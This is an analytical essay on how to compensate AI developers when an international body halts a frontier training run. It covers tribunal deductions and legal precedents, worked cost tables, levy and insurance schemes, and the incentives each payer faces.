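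The loss of a lead over rivals is the hardest loss to prove. It may also be the largest, because customers who switch to a competitor may not return. In thezvi's reading of Anthropic's prospectus, the company claims that it will lose to its rivals if it does not use its models to speed up the development of new ones. A halted developer could cite a statement like that to show that every week matters, but the international body could also cite it to show why it had to act quickly.

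The lead would also be hard to value, because revenue depends on prices, marketing and the quality of competing models, and rivals have their own delays. If the order stopped a whole class of runs, the developer's closest competitors may have lost the same thirty days, leaving its relative position much the same. The Chorzów ruling on competition suggests that a tribunal would reject this part of the claim unless the developer could tie it to particular lost customers.

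### What a tribunal would deduct

A tribunal would first subtract anything the developer saved. Electricity would be a small deduction. If idling each chip cuts power use by 1.3 kilowatts, including cooling, and power costs 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, the illustrative cluster saves about $5.6 million in thirty days. If the developer rents the chips, that saving may go to the chip owner instead.

Whether the chips could do other work affects the claim far more. A claimant has to take reasonable steps to reduce its loss, so the tribunal would deduct whatever the developer earned, or could reasonably have earned, by using the chips for something else. Anthropic calls its compute "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and says that customers want more than it can supply, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. If a developer in that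 position brought a claim, the international body would argue that the idle chips could have served waiting customers.

On that argument, the developer might have no loss. Tom's Hardware puts Anthropic's revenue at $2.08 for every dollar of compute in the second quarter of 2026. Half the illustrative cluster costs $108 million over thirty days. At that rate, it would earn about $225 million, slightly more than the whole cluster costs. The developer could answer that this rate is an average and that extra capacity might earn much less. The developer might also need weeks to move chips and software from training to serving customers.

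The developer's own conduct can reduce the award further. In 2006 Ecuador cancelled Occidental's oil contract after the company had transferred part of its interest without the required approval. A tribunal found the cancellation disproportionate, but cut the damages by 25 per cent because of the company's breach. An undeclared change to a training run could also reduce an award. Judging by the Schneider Electric case, so could giving up the chip lease too early.

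Finally, a lawful order might have stopped the run anyway. The US company Bilcon wanted to open a quarry in Nova Scotia, but Canada rejected it after an environmental review that a NAFTA tribunal found unfair. Bilcon claimed more than $440 million. The tribunal was not convinced that a fair review would have approved the quarry, and awarded $7 million. Law360's *Canada Owes US Concrete Co. $7M In NAFTA Dispute* describes this as the value of the lost opportunity.

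Tribunals can handle this uncertainty in two ways. Suppose there was a 70 per cent chance that the body would have issued the same order on the same day if it had followed its rules. Under an all-or-nothing test, the developer would get nothing, because the run would probably have stopped anyway. A tribunal that compensated for the lost chance would award 30 per cent of the loss.

### The illustrative run over thirty days

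The table applies two of these deductions to the illustrative run, assuming the chips are rented and the other work is worth what the chips cost. The last step follows the *Devas* tribunal, which attributed 60 per cent of India's measure to security interests.

| Step | Remaining claim |
|---|---|
| Thirty idle days at $7.2 million a day | $216 million |
| Half the capacity does other work | $108 million |
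| The tribunal finds 60 per cent of the halt justified on security grounds | $43.2 million |

The developer would recover a fifth of its chip bill. Restart costs of $15.3 million would add about $6 million after the same 60 per cent reduction. Interest could add more if the case were slow. At 5 per cent a year, compounded annually, $43.2 million would grow to about $52.5 million in four years.

Legal costs would reduce what a developer kept. In *Opinion on Costs*, his dissent in *S.D. Myers*, Schwartz records that the company asked for about C$4.4 million in legal and arbitration costs, against an award of roughly C$8 million with interest. It appears to have recovered less than C$1 million of those costs.

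### One estimate of lost revenue

A halted developer could lose more from delayed sales than from idle chips, even if the new model would have raised revenue only slightly. The example below uses Anthropic's figures because they are public and recent. Anthropic has made no such claim for compensation.

According to Rijo, the company's revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $185 million a day. Suppose a halt delays a new model by thirty days, and the model would have increased revenue by a fixed percentage from its first day. The last column applies Tom's Hardware's estimate that Anthropic kept 66 cents of each dollar of revenue in the first half of the year after paying for serving, partner fees and marketing.

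| Assumed increase in revenue | Revenue lost in 30 days | Left after those costs |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $55 million | $37 million |
| 5% | $277 million | $183 million |
| 10% | $554 million | $366 million |
| 20% | $1.11 billion | $732 million |

An increase of about 6 per cent would exceed the full $216 million for idle chips. If the developer's expert said 20 per cent and the body's expert said 1 per cent, their estimates would differ by almost $700 million. After the 60 per cent security reduction, the 10 per cent estimate would still leave $146 million, more than three times the award for idle compute.

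Choosing between the experts would be difficult. thezvi puts Anthropic's revenue growth in that quarter at 45 per cent, or about 13 per cent a month. An expert would have to separate the effect of one release from growth that was already faster than the assumed 10 per cent increase.

The figures also assume that the sales are lost for good. If the model instead sells for a year whenever it is released, and earns $366 million every thirty days after costs, it earns about $4.5 billion in total. Receiving all of that thirty days late, at an interest rate of 8.5 per cent, costs the developer about $31 million. The award could therefore differ by a factor of twelve depending on whether the tribunal decides the sales were lost or only delayed.

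### Caps, daily rates and direct costs

A treaty could avoid much of this argument by limiting what developers can claim. None of the draft treaties does so, and the options below are illustrations.

Compensation limited to direct costs would cover idle compute, other unavoidable bills and the restart, but not lost sales or any lost lead over competitors. A standard clause in American federal construction contracts works similarly. If the government suspends the work for an unreasonable time, it pays the contractor's extra costs, "excluding profit". It pays nothing to the extent that the contractor's own fault, or some other cause, would have stopped the work anyway. The clause is a good model for a training halt because a developer could likewise prove its costs from its accounts. The drawback is that the body could ignore the uncompensated losses, which may be the largest part of the total,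 when deciding how long to keep a run stopped.

Shipping contracts use a simpler arrangement called demurrage, in which a customer that takes longer than agreed to load or unload a ship pays the owner a fixed daily rate. The owner normally does not have to prove its actual loss. An approval for a training run could set a rate in the same way. At $2 per chip-hour, a third below the assumed market price, the illustrative developer would receive $4.8 million a day, or $144 million for thirty days. If it could keep that money while using the chips for other work, it would have a strong incentive to find such work, but it might profit from the halt. The treaty could therefore reduce the payment by part of what the developer earned from that work.

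Raising the rate over time could also encourage prompt decisions. Suppose the body paid $4.8 million a day for the first 21 days, the time the sample timetable allows for a ruling, and the full $7.2 million a day after that. A 30-day halt would cost it $165.6 million. The higher rate should not apply to delays the developer causes.

A cap on the total would make the body's budget more predictable, but the body would pay nothing for the later days of a long halt. With a cap of $100 million and a daily cost of $7.2 million, the body would reach the limit on the fourteenth day, and the developer would bear the full cost of every day after that. A cap on the daily rate avoids this problem because the body keeps paying for as long as the run is stopped.

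### Compensation in time

A treaty could also give back some of the time a developer has lost. American patent law does this for drug companies, whose patents run while they are testing a medicine and waiting for permission to sell it. Under a 1984 law, a company can apply to extend a patent by half the time spent on clinical testing and all the time the regulator spent reviewing the application. It does not have to show that the regulator did anything wrong. The law counts only time after the patent was granted and subtracts periods when the company did not work diligently. The extension cannot exceed five years or leave more than fourteen years of patent protection after approval. Six years of testing and two years of review would give five extra years.

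The same formula could work for a halt. Suppose the illustrative run stops for 30 days. The panel takes 21 days to rule, including two days of delay caused by the developer, and the body takes nine more to carry out a ruling in the developer's favour. The developer would be credited with half of the panel's other 19 days and all of the last nine, a total of 18.5 days.

The harder part is deciding what the developer can use the credit for. If the approval to train has an expiry date, the body should extend it by at least the length of the halt, or the developer could lose the right to finish the run. The credit could also move the developer's next application forward in the queue. Neither would cost much, although priority must not shorten the safety review.

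The body might instead delay competing runs to restore the developer's lead. This would come closest to replacing what the developer lost, but the competitors did nothing wrong and might claim compensation themselves. Their customers would also have to wait for better models.

Extra time is less reliable compensation for an AI developer than for a drug company. A patent keeps competitors from selling the same drug, so extra years of protection can be very valuable. Approval to train gives no such protection, and a competitor may release a better model before the developer can use its extra days. A developer that ran out of money during the halt could not use them.

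## Who should bear the cost

Who pays for a halt affects how readily the body stops a run, how developers plan their runs and how honest everyone is with the inspectors. Economists have studied a similar problem since the 1980s, mostly in cases where a government may take land for a road or forbid its owner to build on it. None of the draft treaties specifies who should pay, so the schemes below are illustrations except where a precedent is named.

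### When the body pays nothing

Suppose a run has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing $10 billion of harm. The expected harm is $10 million, while a 21-day halt would cost the illustrative run $151.2 million in chip time. The halt is not worth its cost, but a body that never pays compensation loses nothing by ordering it. Economists call it fiscal illusion when officials count only what a decision costs their own budget. *The Taking of Land* (Blume, Rubinfeld and Shapiro, 1984) concluded that a government that does this may have to pay compensation before it will take the owner's loss seriously.

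Fiscal illusion is the idea that officials give too little weight to losses their government does not have to compensate. Kaplow (2003), in *Transition Policy*, finds this argument incomplete, because officials do not personally receive the benefits of their decisions either. He adds that small groups whose members each stand to lose a lot tend to organise well. AI developers are few and rich, so an international body might give their losses too much weight even if it never had to compensate them. Compensation could even lead to more halts, because a developer that expects payment has less reason to fight the order. The evidence is limited. Kaplow cites a 1979 study in which American federal highway money shifted towards states with lower compensation requirements, which is consistent with fiscal illusion, but highway spending is very different from AI regulation.

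The risk of careless halts is probably greatest when the body's leading members have developers that compete with the halted one.

### When the developer cannot lose

Full compensation creates the opposite problem. *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions* (Kaplow, 1986) argued that uncertainty about government policy is much like any other business risk. Kaplow's later paper compares it to flood risk. People who expect the government to pay for flood damage build too much on flood plains, and a company that expects payment if its product is banned invests too much in products that may prove harmful.

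Miceli and Segerson (2007), in *Private Property, Public Use, and Just Compensation*, set out a simple version of Blume and colleagues' model. An owner spends x on a property, which is then worth V(x), and there is a chance p that the government takes it. The owner should stop spending when another dollar adds only a dollar of expected value, which is when (1 − p) × V′(x) = 1, where V′(x) is the value that the last dollar adds. An owner who would receive the full value as compensation ignores p and keeps spending until V′(x) = 1.

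Suppose, for example, that a finished training run is worth 40 times the square root of what the developer spends on it, both in millions of dollars. Suppose also that there is a 20 per cent chance of a halt that makes the run worthless.

| Spending | Value if finished | Expected profit, no compensation | Expected profit, half the value paid | Expected profit, full value paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
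| $256 million | $640 million | **$256 million** | $320 million | $384 million |
| $324 million | $720 million | $252 million | **$324 million** | $396 million |
| $400 million | $800 million | $240 million | $320 million | **$400 million** |

The bold figures show the developer's best choice under each rule. Compensation only moves money between parties, so the "no compensation" column also shows what the run is worth to society, leaving aside any harm the halt prevents. Full compensation leads the developer to spend $144 million more and leaves society $16 million worse off. Half compensation costs society only $4 million, which is one reason to consider paying part of the loss.

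Refunding only what the developer spent does not solve the problem, because its spending then costs it nothing in the 20 per cent of cases that end in a halt, and it again does best by spending $400 million. A fixed sum works. If the body pays $640 million after a halt regardless of what the developer spent, the developer earns more by spending $256 million than $400 million. The daily rate per chip-hour suggested earlier falls between the two, because it rises with the number of chips but not with their price.

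Compensation can also make a developer choose a riskier design. Suppose two designs each cost $256 million. The riskier one is worth $640 million if completed and has a 20 per cent chance of being halted, while the safer one is worth $600 million and has a 5 per cent chance. Without compensation, the safer design is the better choice because its expected value before costs is $570 million, against $512 million for the riskier one. With full compensation, the developer receives the design's full value even if the run is halted, so it chooses the riskier design.

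These examples exaggerate the effect of a short halt, which delays a run but rarely makes it worthless. They are also more persuasive about justified halts than mistaken ones. Kaplow accepts that discouraging investment does harm when the government bans a beneficial product. A treaty that pays only for mistaken halts leaves the developer to bear the cost when the danger is real, though it still compensates a developer whose harmless design was always likely to look alarming.

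Paying no compensation also distorts decisions. Miceli and Segerson describe landowners who cut down their timber early, before anyone finds an endangered species in it. A developer might likewise rush to finish a run before the evaluators can test it. It might also spend so much on the run that the body hesitates to stop it.

### When the body fears the bill

Suppose the chance of disaster is 1 per cent and the harm would be $100 billion. The expected harm is $1 billion, so a 21-day halt costing $151.2 million is worthwhile. But if the body must pay for mistaken halts, it has a 99 per cent chance of paying and an expected bill of about $150 million, while preventing a disaster adds nothing to its budget. Kaplow warns that a government which bears all the costs of its decisions and none of the benefits may do too little, and the EU judges in the MyTravel merger case had a similar worry.

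A cap would limit what the body pays. The international funds that compensate victims of oil spills cap compensation at about £780 million per spill, including the optional top layer, according to IOPC Funds (2025). But once the body expects to reach its cap, further days of delay cost it nothing more.

Another reply is to pay only for unlawful halts. Miceli and Segerson (1994) proposed a similar rule in *Regulatory Takings*, under which the government pays full compensation if a regulation's costs exceed its benefits and nothing otherwise. A regulator that issues only worthwhile regulations then never has to pay, so it has no reason to hesitate, and owners who expect no payment do not overinvest. Applied to AI, the rule would require a tribunal to estimate the chance and size of a catastrophe, which is usually what the two sides disagree about. Lawfulness is easier to judge but a poor substitute,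 because the body would pay if it missed a procedural step but not if it issued a foolish order that followed the rules.

Kaplow's more basic objection is that anyone who can identify a bad decision would do better to correct it than to award money for it. He allows that the prospect of paying might improve the initial decision. That matters for a training halt because the developer may lose three weeks before the panel can correct anything.

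The third reply is to make someone other than the body pay. This removes the body's fear of the bill but brings back fiscal illusion, because the body can overlook costs it doesn't pay. As a compromise, the body could pay a small share from its own budget, perhaps 10 per cent. A mistaken 21-day halt would then cost it up to $15 million, enough for its finance committee to ask questions but not to threaten its work.

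### How each payer changes the incentives

| Payer | Incentive to halt | Incentive to appeal | Incentive to report honestly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The body has no financial reason to hold back | The developer appeals only to restart sooner | The developer has a strong reason to hide bad results |
| Host state | The body orders freely, but the state may enforce slowly | The state may support the developer's appeal | The state may avoid looking for undeclared runs |
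| All member states | Large contributors may press for fewer halts | The developer appeals for money as well as time | Little effect on states, since each pays only a share |
| Levy fund | The body orders freely unless contributors object | Other developers may oppose the claim | Developers gain by understating their compute |
| Insurer | The body orders freely | The insurer presses the developer to appeal | A developer that hides a risk may lose its cover |
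| Accusing state | The body sees fewer accusations, true or false | The accuser helps to defend the order | States may keep quiet about uncertain dangers |

### The developer and its staff

Under the superintelligence drafts, the loss stays with the developer unless some other body of law shifts it. American mining law adds a duty to employees, set out in section 111 of the Mine Act. If a federal order closes a mine, the operator must pay the idled miners for the rest of their shift and up to four hours of the next, even if a review later overturns the order. If the mine closed because the operator broke a mandatory safety standard, the miners can get up to a week's lost pay once the order is final. An operator that ignores an order owes the miners full pay on top of their wages for the work they did while it was in force.

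This rule gives workers less reason to keep quiet about a danger, since reporting it is less likely to cost them and their colleagues a day's wages. It would also be cheap for an AI developer. If 500 people worked on the illustrative run at $1,500 a day each, five days' pay would total $3.75 million, about the cost of half a day of chip time.

After a fatal accident at a West Virginia coal mine in 1980, the miners left for an unpaid memorial period before the closure order arrived. In *Local Union No. 781 v. Eastern Associated Coal Corp* (1981), the commission that hears mine safety disputes (FMSHRC) held that they were not entitled to pay under section 111. An AI version of the rule should also cover staff whose employer stops a run voluntarily after a warning. Otherwise, they would lose pay because their employer acted early.

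### The host state or all the members

A host state that had to pay compensation would bear the whole cost of a halt that also protects other countries. It might enforce the order slowly, as it might when it fears an investment claim, and would have little reason to search for undeclared runs. It could also demand money from foreign developers before letting them build. The closest precedent is the American law that lets companies sue the United States when international chemical weapons inspectors take their property. That law at least gives companies a defendant that can pay.

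Splitting the cost among all member states better matches the worldwide benefit of a halt. The United Nations in effect did this when it compensated foreign nationals for harm from its operation in the Congo. A state with a 20 per cent budget share would pay about $30 million towards an award of $151.2 million. That might make it more careful about voting for a halt, although a state with a competing developer might willingly pay $30 million to delay a rival by three weeks. Members with no AI industry would probably object to compensating some of the world's richest companies. Contributions would have to be compulsory, because states voluntarily gave only a small part of the money the United Nations sought for Haiti after the cholera outbreak.

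### The oil-pollution funds

The best working model for a levy is the International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds, which governments run and oil companies finance. The Funds have paid £823 million since 1978, according to their *2025 Annual Report* (2026).

According to the IOPC Funds' guide for contributors, a company pays a levy if it receives more than 150,000 tonnes of crude or heavy fuel oil by sea in a member state in one year. The state reports the quantity, and the company pays the fund directly. The general levy for 2025 was £8 million on about 1.45 billion tonnes, or roughly half a penny per tonne. If a spill costs more than about £4 million, the organisation sets up a separate fund for it and charges companies according to the oil they received in the year before the spill, so they cannot reduce their share by importing less afterwards. The organisation returns any money left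 over. After the *Erika* spill off France in 1999, companies paid £118 million and later received £51.2 million back.

For AI, charges could be based on compute instead of tonnes of oil. The superintelligence drafts already require states to report larger runs, so the body would have much of the data it needed to calculate the charges.

A levy gives those who pay it a reason to report less. At the end of 2025, thirty members of the main oil spill compensation fund had reports outstanding, and the Dominican Republic was 26 years behind. The fund now postpones payments to a state's public authorities if the state is at least two years behind with its reports or its companies are at least two years behind with their contributions. Since 2023, the fund's director has also been able to send invoices based on estimates. An AI fund could refuse to pay a developer that had not declared all its training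 runs, and could estimate missing figures from chip purchases or electricity use.

Another difficulty is that few companies train frontier models. A developer responsible for 30 per cent of the world's large-run compute would pay 30 per cent of its own compensation. Even the oil funds had trouble with large contributors. When the optional top fund raised its first levy in 2006, Japan accounted for almost 32 per cent of the oil, but a temporary rule limited its share of the levy to 20 per cent, and companies elsewhere made up the difference.

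In the oil system, the shipowner's insurer usually pays the first part of a claim, and the levy covers costs above that. Shipowners and oil companies have agreed to correct the balance if a review shows that either side has borne more than 60 per cent of the total, according to Comité Maritime International's *International Maritime Organization. The IOPC Funds* (2025). An AI treaty could similarly have the developer bear the costs of the first week of a halt and the fund pay the rest, which would give the developer a reason to avoid suspicious conduct.

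### What a levy might cost

Suppose developers start 50 large runs a year, and the body mistakenly halts 4 per cent of them, or two a year, for 21 days each. Each halt interrupts $151.2 million of chip time, but developers use half the capacity for other work, so the average award is $75.6 million. The fund would pay two awards a year, totalling $151.2 million, which requires a levy of about $3 million per run. A 100-day run on the illustrative cluster costs $720 million in chip time, so the levy would add about 0.4 per cent to that cost.

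Nobody knows the true rate of mistaken halts, so the table shows the charge per run under other assumptions, without administrative costs.

| Share of runs mistakenly halted | Average award of $75.6 million | Average award of $151.2 million |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $1.5 million | $3 million |
| 4% | $3 million | $6 million |
| 10% | $7.6 million | $15.1 million |

The number of runs affects how much the bill varies from year to year, but not the average charge. If mistakes are unrelated, 50 runs and a 4 per cent rate would bring five or more mistaken halts in about one year in twenty, and the fund would then need at least $378 million. If one mistaken order stopped all 50 runs, the awards would total $3.78 billion and each developer would in effect pay for its own award. The fund could spread the bill over several years, as the oil fund did with its levies for the *Prestige* spill, which fell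 due between 2004 and 2014, but developers as a group would still bear the loss. Only money from outside the industry, most likely from member states, would insure them against a mistaken halt on a whole class of runs.

A levy proportional to the run's value could also discourage the overinvestment described earlier. Miceli and Segerson show that funding compensation through a tax proportional to owners' property values cancels the distortion, and Miceli (2007) reaches the same conclusion in *Public Goods, Taxes, and Takings*. In the earlier example, a charge of 20 per cent of the run's value would cover the expected compensation. The developer would earn $256 million on the smaller run and $240 million on the larger one, so it would choose the smaller. A flat fee per run would not have this effect. A charge based on compute would rise with the size of the run, but it would be the same for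 safe and risky designs of the same size. The fund could partly correct this by charging more to developers that had given inspectors good reason for suspicion in the past.

### Private insurance

In *Government Relief for Risk Associated with Government Action*, Kaplow (1992) argued that government relief is inefficient even when private insurance works imperfectly, because it shields people from some of the effects of their own actions. He would generally leave such risks to the market. An insurer can charge more for a risky run, demand safety tests before offering cover, and refuse to pay a developer that concealed its logs. Shareholders in large companies can also spread their risk by owning other shares, as Kaplow points out, though the founder of a small AI company usually cannot.

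An insurer would be hard to find. Masur and Nash (2010) concluded that private markets cannot price the risk of legal change well enough, so governments have to provide any relief. Shavell (2014) notes that Masur and Nash, like an earlier pair of authors, observed that there was no insurance against the legal risks they studied. Some foreign investors can buy cover against expropriation, including from an arm of the World Bank. But an insurer covering halts to training runs would have no past halts from which to set a premium, and a halt on a class of runs could bring claims from all its customers at once. Insurance might become practical after the body had operated for some years, perhaps for the first layer of losses, as with oil tankers.

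### The state that made the accusation

If a false accusation from a rival government caused the halt, that government is an obvious candidate to pay. The closest precedent is Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention. It lets a member demand a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a site in another member state, but the member must avoid unfounded requests. The Convention's Executive Council has 12 hours to block a request it considers frivolous or abusive. Blocking requires a three-quarters majority, and the two states involved cannot vote. After the inspection, the Council considers whether the requesting state abused its right. If it did, the Council must examine whether that state should bear any of the costs (paragraph 23).

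The Council does not have to make the requesting state pay, and it appears never to have considered the question, because no member is known to have requested a challenge inspection. A long training halt costs far more than an inspection, so the threat of a bill would deter accusations much more strongly in AI. Suppose a government believes there is a 10 per cent chance that a foreign run is dangerous. If it had to pay for every accusation that proved wrong, the expected cost of reporting its suspicion would be about $136 million for a 21-day halt. Other states would want to hear about a danger that likely, so the accuser should pay only if it knew the claim was false or made it recklessly.

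Injunction bonds in American courts are another way to secure payment. A company that asks a federal court to stop a competitor's project before trial must normally post a bond, which covers the competitor's losses if the injunction was wrongful. The judge sets the amount, and the competitor usually cannot recover more than that. The federal government does not have to post a bond, so the precedent fits an accusing state or a rival company better than the international body.

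An accusing state could deposit $50.4 million, the value of the chip time that the illustrative run would lose before the first ruling on day 7 of the sample timetable. It would get the money back unless the panel found that it had abused the procedure. A poor state might be unable to afford the deposit, so the treaty could scale it to each member's budget share. A rich state might be willing to lose $50.4 million to delay a competitor, so the treaty could also bar a state that abused the procedure from triggering another halt before showing the panel its evidence.
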